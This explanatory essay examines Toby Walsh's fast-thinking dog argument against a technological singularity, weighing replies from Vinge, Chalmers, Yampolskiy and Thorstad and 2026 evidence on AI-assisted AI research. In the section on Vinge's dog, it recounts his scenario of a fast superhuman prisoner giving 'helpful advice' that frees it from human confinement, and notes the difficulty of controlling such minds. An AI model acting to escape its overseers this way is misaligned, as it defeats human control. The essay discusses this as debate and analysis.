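# Toby Walsh's fast-thinking dog argument against the technological singularity

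## What does the fast-thinking dog argument say?

The fast-thinking dog argument is an objection to the idea of a technological singularity, a moment when machine intelligence begins runaway growth and soon far exceeds human intelligence. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, put it forward under that name in 2016. He argues that a dog with a faster brain would still be a dog and would still not play chess, so faster hardware alone will not produce a mind greater than ours.

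The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quotes this proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but Walsh leaves it out. Good's reasoning depends on the machine's skill at design, not on its speed.

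Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defines the singularity as the point at which we build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself to be more intelligent, and at which its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. He raises two minor objections about the mathematics. First, the function 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity because it goes to infinity at t = 1, but many proponents argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential function such as 2^t stays finite at every date. Second, whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, because an exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Walsh sets this second objection aside by supposing that some reasonable scale of intelligence exists.

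That supposition matters more to the dog argument than Walsh acknowledges. If intelligence were measured in thoughts per second, a fast enough dog would be a genius. The argument works only if intelligence is measured by the ability to do things like play chess, and most people would accept such a measure.

### The claim about silicon, and the dog

Walsh is responding to a claim about hardware. He writes that proponents of the singularity, none of whom he names at this point, hold that silicon has a large speed advantage over the brain's "wetware" and that this advantage doubles about every two years. The doubling comes from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. If machines already run faster than brains and the gap keeps widening, it can seem that they must eventually overtake us.

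Walsh's 2016 answer is that speed alone "does not bring increased intelligence", and that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess". (The paper misprints "alone" as "along".) He says intelligence, at least in humans, depends on many other things, including years of experience and training, and he finds it "not at all clear" that a higher clock speed could short-circuit them.

Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who he thinks put the argument eloquently in 2008. Only the last of the four quoted sentences is about the argument. In it, Pinker wrote that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". In the other three, he dismisses the singularity because being able to imagine a future is not evidence for it, and gives domed cities and jet-pack commuting as examples. That point about failed forecasts is independent of Walsh's claim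 that speed doesn't make minds smarter.

Walsh discusses the dog at greater length in his book *2062: The World That AI Made* (2018), in a passage excerpted in Scroll.in. By then he allows that computer speeds may have levelled off, though machines still process data faster by working in parallel. He then asks readers to imagine speeding up their own dog's brain. The dog would still be unable to hold a conversation, play chess or write a sonnet, in part because it has no complex language. It would still dream of squirrels and sticks, and it might have these thoughts sooner, but they would probably not be much deeper. The dog lacks the trained intuitions and common-sense knowledge that people build up over years, as well as their developed ability to abstract, which means applying an idea from an old situation to a new one.

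Put as premises and a conclusion, the two versions together come to something like this:

1. Speeding up a mind, and changing nothing else about it, gives the same thoughts in less time.
2. Abilities such as conversation and chess depend on things other than speed, including language, experience and abstraction.
3. A dog lacks some of these things, so a faster dog still lacks the abilities.
4. Machine intelligence likewise depends on things other than speed.
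5. Therefore silicon's speed advantage will not, on its own, carry machines past human intelligence or into a singularity.

In the third step, the dog serves as a counterexample to the claim that more speed always means more intelligence. One clear counterexample refutes a claim with "always" in it, so anyone who holds this one has to explain the dog. The step from dogs to machines rests on a different kind of support. Walsh bases it on what he knows about how people learn, and he hedges it ("at least for humans"). The thought experiment doesn't show whether a machine would lack what the dog lacks or already have most of it.

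### How much is Walsh claiming?

Walsh argues that speed is not enough for superhuman intelligence. He does not make the stronger claim that speed contributes nothing to intelligence, which critics will find much easier to refute. Two of his sentences come close to it: speed "does not bring increased intelligence" in 2016, and in 2018 faster computers "will not yield higher intelligence". But both include the word "alone", and the surrounding sentences make clear that he thinks speed helps. Moore's Law "has certainly helped AI", he writes, because systems now learn from bigger data sets and learn more quickly, and faster computers "will certainly help us build artificial intelligence". In the book, he writes that processing speed alone "probably won't get us to the singularity".

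Walsh's argument is best read as a modest claim. Speed can help a great deal when combined with other things, such as a learning method and a large store of data, but Walsh denies that it can replace them. Yorick Wilks (2019), another veteran of AI research, reached a similar view from the engineering side. He argued that recognising patterns depends more on a large memory with efficient indexing and retrieval than on raw speed, which engineers can always raise by adding parallel hardware. He therefore found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence.

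The dog example is only about speed, but Walsh's 2016 paper makes a broader claim, that intelligence is "much more than thinking faster or longer about a problem". Thinking faster means doing the same computation in less time, while thinking longer means doing more computation on the same problem.

A mind that works at *s* steps per second finishes a problem that needs *N* steps in *N*/*s* seconds. Doubling *s* halves the time, but the mind takes the same steps and reaches the same answer, so a slower mind can do just as well if time doesn't matter. Increasing *N* can improve the answer itself. A chess program that looks eight moves ahead may well choose a better move than the same program looking four moves ahead, whether it runs on a slow machine or a fast one.

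Speed affects how much thinking a mind can do only when there is a deadline. A mind that takes *s* steps per unit of time gets through *s* × *T* steps in a fixed time *T*, so a faster mind gets through more. That may matter a lot in a chess game with a clock or a race between rivals.

Walsh conflates thinking faster with thinking longer, and this is visible in his book. He describes the view he opposes as the expectation that machines will become smarter than us by thinking "longer and harder" about problems. His reply is about processing speed, and his summary says only that intelligence is much more than thinking *faster*. He could fairly say the same of thinking longer, since "much more than" means only that it is not the whole of intelligence. But a dog that has its usual thoughts sooner is evidence about speed. To be evidence about thinking longer, the dog would need a great deal of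 extra thinking time, which it does have in the version Walsh borrowed.

### Vinge's dog

Walsh says he is adapting an idea from Vinge. According to Walsh's paper, many people credit Vinge with the idea of the singularity. Vinge presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 and argued in it that the singularity was coming. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

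Vinge mentions the dog in a parenthesis while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using their results safely. Vinge thought this hopeless. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge called this fast-thinking form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for something beyond a human-equivalent mind running faster. He found it hard to describe, but he thought the difference was profound. To illustrate it, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

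At the million-fold ratio Vinge had just used for the prisoner, the dog would live its thousand years in under nine hours. This is a better test than Walsh's, because Vinge's dog has a thousand years as well as speed, and the reader is still inclined to answer no. In an edited text of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge also writes that a mind that stays at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years.

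Vinge thought speed had some value, since the weakly superhuman prisoner he imagines still gets out of the house. He also thought hardware alone would not be enough. He based his date largely on the hardware trend, but expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts. He and Walsh hardly disagree on the narrow question of what speed does for a mind.

Right after mentioning the thousand years, Vinge adds that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" before being sped up might give a different result. He takes the dog to show that the coming intelligence will be stranger than a fast human mind, and that people who picture superintelligence as mere speed underrate it. Walsh leaves out the rewiring. He may never have seen that sentence, because it is missing from the slightly edited version he cites, which appeared in *Whole Earth Review*. The omission still matters, because a singularity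 in Walsh's own sense involves a machine that redesigns itself, which is rewiring. The dog example has no bearing on whether that is possible, and Walsh presents his doubts about it in his other arguments.

Walsh's premise was already close to a commonplace among people who took superintelligence seriously, nearly twenty years before he used it against them. In October 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether a human brain, sped up enough, would be a superintelligence, and whether a dog's brain would. Anders Sandberg (1997) replied by separating qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He wrote that speeding up a mind raises only the quantitative kind. His "archetypal example" was "the uploaded dog", a dog whose mind runs on a computer, which would remain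 a dog even if it lived for millennia.

### What Walsh expects of machines

Walsh doubted that machine intelligence would grow exponentially in a runaway process, but he did not argue that machines cannot surpass people. "I am not predicting that AI will fail to achieve super-human intelligence", he wrote in 2016, and he estimated that it was 30 or 40 years away. Without runaway growth, he suggested, people might have to program superhuman machines "painfully ourselves".

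His estimates of when computers will match humans have varied since. In the 2018 book he said it would take at least half a century, and possibly a century or more, although the book's title points to 2062. By July 2025 he expected it sooner. Walsh (2025), in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, thought it reasonable to suppose that AI would match and probably exceed human intelligence within our children's lifetime, and perhaps within our own. In a more recent article for Big Issue, *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, he said he might now retitle the book *2042*.

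Walsh's reasons for staying calm have also changed. The *Big Issue* article retells Good's cascade of self-improving machines without objecting to it. Walsh argues instead that intelligence brings humility, that companies and governments are already a kind of superintelligence, and that competition restrains any one mind. He even lists computers' ability to "calculate faster", along with their better memories, among the reasons to think they will overtake us. This is consistent with the modest reading of the dog argument, on which speed is one advantage among several, but the emphasis is very different from that of 2016.

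Walsh seems to keep both lines of thought in his book *God AI*, published in September 2026. According to a review in The Point, he gives several reasons why human-level and superhuman AI might be out of reach, yet expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime. One reason is another animal comparison. Bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody imagines that they could create something smarter than a bee. This comparison is about whether a mind can design something smarter than itself, rather than about speed.

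In later articles, Walsh uses a dog to stand for humans. *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* (Walsh, 2025) discusses the claim that nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would threaten us because it would be so much cleverer than we are. Walsh writes that this is like asking a dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Thinking faster would not help the dog imagine such a war. He used the comparison again in September 2026 in *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, an article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, where he called the reasoning an "annoying catch-22" and said superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away". He wrote that current models are very good at particular problems but not more intelligent than a human in all domains, though he granted that AI had just solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics.

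## What do Walsh's other five arguments add?

The dog argument is about speed, and many people who expect an intelligence explosion would accept it. In *The Singularity*, six years before Walsh wrote, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumed its main premise, that speeding up a system without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. He argued for an explosion anyway. He reasoned that if people can build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build a still more intelligent one, and so on until a machine is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers needs fast hardware only to show that this would happen soon.

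Walsh's other five arguments concern whether this chain of designers would produce runaway growth in intelligence itself, apart from speed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, responded to each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had made nearly the same arguments himself in 2015, and he thanks Walsh for encouraging the reply. He differs from Walsh mainly in thinking a singularity more likely than not.

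### Is human intelligence a tipping point?

In his "anthropocentric" argument, Walsh objects to the common picture in which machines reach human level and then quickly surpass it. He sees human intelligence as one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. He also asks whether the machine has to beat the average human or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are less special than we thought, and Walsh sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at our level.

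Yampolskiy answers with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, can work out anything a person could by following rules with unlimited time and paper. He takes this to mean that human intelligence is equivalent to a universal computer, a very special machine. But a laptop is universal in the same sense, apart from its finite memory, and so were computers of the 1950s. None of those began to redesign itself, so universality can't be what sets off runaway self-improvement.

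A better reply is that people build AI. Once machines match human AI researchers, they can do the work that improves machines, and a company can run many copies of them. Human level therefore matters because humans do the research now, even if human intelligence isn't special in any other way.

Walsh anticipates a version of this and says it assumes its conclusion, because human-level designers may not be clever enough to design the machine that starts a runaway. He is right that nothing guarantees they would be, since machines that match today's researchers guarantee only more of the same progress. But Chalmers points out that the chain could start with a system far below human level overall, provided it could improve itself. He also restates his argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs only some capacity, perhaps programming ability, where increases make a system proportionately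 better at creating systems with more of that capacity and also improve its other abilities.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a present-day case of this kind in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He describes OpenAI's GPT-6 as a system that can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He expects a similarly lopsided system, good at AI research and poor at much else, to produce successors that are good at nearly everything. Walsh leaves room for this, because he grants that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point and disputes only the assumption that it must be the human level.

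### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh considers the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. He argues that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve at it. A network that learns to recognise speech does not also learn to improve its learning algorithm. In 2016 he wrote that "the deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves" and that every improvement to them had come from people's hard work. Humans, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. IQ scores, before testers readjust them to a fixed average, have risen only slowly over a century.

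Walsh accuses Chalmers of confusing the two abilities, and quotes his claim that after producing an AI by machine learning "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". But the "we" includes human engineers. Chalmers is distinguishing methods of building AI that engineers can easily extend, such as machine learning, from methods they may not be able to extend, such as copying a brain. Walsh's distinction is a stronger objection to a later step, the proportionality thesis, which assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in his argument, and concedes that it would fail if more intelligent systems were not better designers.

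Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, so it will improve itself if improvement is possible. That is true, but only of a machine that is already superintelligent. Yampolskiy doesn't rely on this reply much, and he thinks the objection it answers is probably the strongest of Walsh's.

Ten years later, some evidence now counts against Walsh's remark about deep learning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. A more telling figure from Anthropic, cited by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026,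 up from under 1% in February.

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting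 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public.

Models did less well on other METR tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder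 to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Walsh's distinction holds up better than the evidence he gave for it. Models now do part of the work of improving models. They do it best where a computer can check the answer, and less reliably where somebody has to decide what is worth trying. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At present it is mostly a company, in which people and models build the next model together. This is compatible with Good's argument, which requires only that machines design better machines.

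### Would the gains shrink?

Machines that can improve themselves might still improve by less each time. Walsh observes that AI systems tend to make easy gains early and then struggle. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, he writes, the system "will never get beyond doubling its overall intelligence".

Whether that is right depends on the first step, which Walsh doesn't specify. Call the starting level 1. If the first gain is 1/2, the level approaches

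1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

which is a doubling. If the first gain is 100%, the level approaches 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 3, a tripling. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, with *r* less than 1, the limit is 1 + *g*/(1 − *r*). Suppose the first gain is 1/2 again but the gains shrink by only a tenth each time. The limit is then 6, and if they shrink by a hundredth it is 51. A process with a ceiling can still go a very long way. It can also go almost nowhere: Chalmers considers generations that improve on their predecessors by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and that series stops about 21% above its starting point.

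Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains need not have a ceiling. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, eventually exceeds any number, but it grows slowly. The sum passes 10 only after 12,367 terms, and 20 only after about 272 million. If machine intelligence followed this series, it would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations, much more slowly than exponential growth. It would have no limit, but it would not run away unless the generations also came faster and faster. Yampolskiy also suggests, more relevantly, that a better system may make more valuable discoveries, in which case the gains might not shrink.

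We can't tell from arithmetic which series applies. As evidence that improvement gets harder, Walsh cites the "complexity brake" that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves described in 2011. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. An AI could therefore get better at research and still progress more slowly, because the problems were getting harder faster than it was improving.

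The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest version of this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's Law going from 1971 to 2014 only by putting far more money and people into research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

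Thorstad also finds that Chalmers offers very little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. This second objection is the same as Walsh's meta-intelligence point, and it also applies to I. J. Good's original argument.

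The fishing argument is incomplete, though. Chips kept improving exponentially for decades because research effort grew along with the difficulty, and in an intelligence explosion the machines themselves would supply the extra effort. The outcome depends on whether each gain in ability adds more research effort than the next gain requires. Thorstad replies that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster.

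In autumn 2026, Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, and Patel took opposing views on this. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, a 10% gain in ability now leads to a further gain of 1% or 2%, which leads to a still smaller one, and the total comes to between 11% and 12.5%. This is a numerical example of Walsh's shrinking series. Naam still expects very fast progress, and says he could be wrong. In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) concludes that running huge numbers of AI agents in parallel adds speed more than intelligence, which is the distinction Walsh draws with his fast-thinking dog.

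Patel expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models already excel at. A laboratory can measure whether a new training recipe works, and has little need for a theory of why. He answers the objection that choosing what to measure is most of the job by saying that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. In his own study, he found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. Researchers had improved the data mainly by filtering it and generating synthetic text, which requires no expertise outside machine learning.

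Most of this supports the view that machines will soon be able to do AI research. It is less informative about whether the returns to that research will hold up, which Naam sees as the difficulty. In September, before METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic, Naam wrote that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. In November he criticized the benchmarks instead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those that OpenAI's models managed on the company's own work, and 41 times those at Google.

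Tom Davidson, who studies AI take-off, separates the two issues more cleanly than either of them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage but strengthen the second less, because research also needs computers to run experiments, and a shortage of them could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". That seems about right, and well-informed people still disagree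 widely. In Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

### Growth on which scale?

All of these sums treat intelligence as a quantity with a natural scale, so Walsh's remark that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale counts against his argument as well as for it. Suppose a system gets half its answers right, and its accuracy then rises by 25 percentage points, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards 100%. These are Walsh's halving gains, and accuracy never more than doubles. But over the same generations the system goes from one error in every 2 answers to one in 4, one in 8 and one in 16, so its reliability, measured by how long it works between errors, grows exponentially for ever.

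Chalmers concedes that his argument will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. He asks only for a scale that fits our intuitive judgements of intelligence, which is close to what Walsh assumes. The most popular current scale is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take about 2. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doubling on METR's chart is good evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't show that intelligence is doubling.

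### Limits and hard problems

Nobody disputes that intelligence has limits of some kind. Walsh mentions the speed of light and the uncertainties of quantum physics. He also mentions Dunbar's number, an apparent ceiling of between 100 and 250 on the number of stable relationships a person can maintain, inferred from the relation between brain size and group size in primates. Intelligence might have a similar ceiling that no law of physics directly imposes.

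A limit on intelligence prevents a singularity in Walsh's sense only if it is low enough. If the limit were a thousand times human ability, Good's intelligence explosion could happen and then stop. Walsh admits he has no reason to place the limit near human ability, but sees little reason to place it far above. Yampolskiy thinks it may be too distant to matter. Chalmers finds it implausible that humans happen to be at the limit, and at least in mathematics, the evidence now supports him. Patel notes that an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

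Thorstad's use of limits is more persuasive because he relies only on the general tendency of rapid growth to level off. In one famous model from 1960, the world's population became infinite by 2026. He also argues that transistors are close to a limit on their size, since those in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But this is mainly a limit on hardware, and Walsh had already argued that faster hardware is not enough.

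The "computational complexity" argument is more exact. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input, *n*. If a problem takes *n*³ steps, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle inputs 10 times larger in the same time, because 10³ = 1,000. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same machine can handle inputs only about 10 units larger, because each doubling of speed adds one unit and 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. If it takes *n*! steps (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), the same speedup raises a limit of 20 items to 22. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. One example is determining whether any given program will ever stop.

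The computational complexity argument is the closest of the five to the dog argument, and the only one backed by proofs. It shows exactly how little extra speed can help on some problems. A more intelligent machine might do better by finding a better method, but for some problems no better method exists. Walsh notes that these results mostly concern worst cases, and that AI often relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough in practice. He replies that heuristics have limits too, and that some problems will be too hard even for a superhuman machine.

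These problems are no doubt beyond machines, but they are beyond people as well. As Yampolskiy points out, a machine could be vastly better than people at science, engineering and AI research without solving a single undecidable problem. To rule out a runaway, Walsh would have to show that designing a better AI is one of these intractable problems, which he doesn't attempt.

Yampolskiy is less convincing when he claims that different kinds of computer, such as quantum computers or some undiscovered form of "hypercomputation", would avoid most of the limits. Quantum computers would not make undecidable problems decidable, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, if slowly. They offer large speed-ups on a few problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers. For blind search, the best possible quantum method cuts 2ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿᐟ², so a machine 1,000 times faster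 gains about 20 units instead of 10. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who writes with alarm about the pace of AI in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), warns at the top of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel. Hypercomputation means computing what no Turing machine can, and nobody has built a device that does it or knows whether physics allows one.

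## How do defenders of speed superintelligence and an intelligence explosion reply?

Most of Walsh's critics accept his claim about the dog but deny that much follows from it about machines. Yampolskiy also doubts the example itself.

### Could the dog learn chess?

Yampolskiy grants that the argument makes intuitive sense, since nobody has trained a dog to play chess, but he thinks intuition can't replace an experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic. Teachers with better methods and more time have taught complex skills to people once dismissed as unable to learn. He suggests that a dog might play "a decent game of chess" after thousands of years of training.

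But this dog would improve through training, which Walsh already counts among the things intelligence needs besides speed. A faster brain would only let the dog finish its lessons in a reasonable time, and its trainer would have to be just as fast. Bostrom uses trained animals to make the opposite point. His examples of minds that lack quality include animals that fall short of human abilities even when "intensely trained by human instructors", as Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). Nobody has trained an animal for a thousand years, so Yampolskiy can't be proved wrong, but the results of animal training so far don't support him.

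Walsh also says that a dog has a neural network "very similar" to a human's. That is a fair description of the kind of cells involved, but not of their number. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017), Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues dissolved one half of the brain of each of two dogs, counted the cell nuclei and doubled the result. They estimated about 528 million neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues used the same method on human brains and found about 16 billion, roughly 30 times as many. Neuron counts are an imperfect guide to ability, and nobody knows how many neurons chess requires, but running a dog's neurons faster would not give it more of them.

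Yampolskiy's second fact is that people missing most of their brain can have nearly normal mental abilities. He cites a case that Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier reported in *The Lancet* in 2007. The patient was a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, whose skull was largely full of fluid. That is a remarkable life for someone in his condition, but "near normal" is generous. His IQ was 75, and about 95% of people score higher. The fluid had squeezed his brain into a thin layer against the skull, so most of its neurons were not necessarily gone. Although the case is good evidence that a human brain can adapt to an extraordinary change of shape, it is weak evidence that a dog's brain could learn what human brains learn.

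Yampolskiy's reply is better. He notes that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would get a higher IQ. This is true, but speed helps only when time is short, and a dog couldn't do a vocabulary test even with no time limit.

The same goes for his comparison with the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up. A slow processor with the right program can recognise speech eventually, and speed lets it keep up with the speaker, but a dog can't play chess even slowly. Yampolskiy had himself taken a position close to Walsh's in 2015, when he wrote that better hardware mostly makes a system faster and that a system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself.

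### Starting from a human mind

Defenders can also accept everything Walsh says about dogs and start instead with a mind that already has language, common sense and the ability to abstract. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is far better. The dog argument is a reason to distinguish the two, but it doesn't show that a speed superintelligence would be harmless or unimpressive.

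The simplest speed superintelligence would be a brain emulation running on fast hardware. A brain emulation is a computer copy of a human brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom as writing that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

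These figures are about right. Four hours at 10,000 times human speed come to 40,000 hours of thought, or about 20 years of full-time work. Eight hours at a million times human speed come to about 900 years of thinking without a break. But the rest of the world would not speed up, so a thesis that required a year of fieldwork would still take a year. Bostrom imagines the mind running at 10,000 times human speed watching a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, though a fall of one metre would actually seem to last about 75 minutes.

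Vinge thought that even this "weak" superhumanity would outwit its keepers. He also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at his million-fold speed the mind would experience those weeks as tens of thousands of years. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, agree that people would find it very hard to control a machine that thought a million times faster than they did. They add that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the dog argument.

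Brain emulation answers Walsh's argument only in part. An emulation's language and common sense come from the copied brain, not the fast processor, so Walsh's claim that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence still stands. Chalmers agrees that emulation alone would not lead past the human level, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer.

This reply removes most of the comfort Walsh's claim might have given. A group of ordinary researchers who could do centuries of work in an afternoon would beat everyone else at anything that depended mainly on thinking, even if they were no more intelligent than their rivals. The reply doesn't depend on emulating a human brain, which nobody has done. It also applies to a machine that reaches human level by some other route. The dog argument gives no reason to think machines can't reach that level, and Walsh himself expects them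 to.

### From speed to quality

A fast mind could also use its time to design a better one. Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first building something more capable. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains that he thinks the forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. Speed alone would not produce quality, but it would allow more time for the research that did. A fast computer scientist might have this indirect reach, but a fast dog would not, because dogs don't design minds at any speed.

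Chalmers describes how quickly this could go. He begins with a speed explosion, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

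2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After *N* generations, 4(1 − 1/2ᴺ) years have passed, and the machines are 2ᴺ times as fast as the first. In theory, infinitely many generations fit into four years. This speedup doesn't make the machines more intelligent, and Chalmers stresses that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. He then combines them by supposing that each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last. The table compares that case with his series of halving gains (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), with speed and intelligence shown as multiples of their starting levels.

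| Generations | Time elapsed | Speed | Intelligence, 10% gain each time | Intelligence, halving gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 8 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 | 2.6 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 4 seconds short of 4 years | 34 million | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| No limit | 4 years | unbounded | unbounded | 1.21 |

Speed determines when the gains in intelligence arrive, but not whether they shrink. With a steady 10% gain, intelligence grows without limit before the four years are up, whereas halving gains produce an extremely fast mind about a fifth more intelligent than the one that started the process. That mind is the closest thing in the debate to Walsh's fast-thinking dog, except that it begins at human level.

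Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process at some point. The total is also four years only if each generation needs the same two years of thought. If each new design takes 50% more thought than the last, the total rises to eight years. If it takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every generation takes two calendar years.

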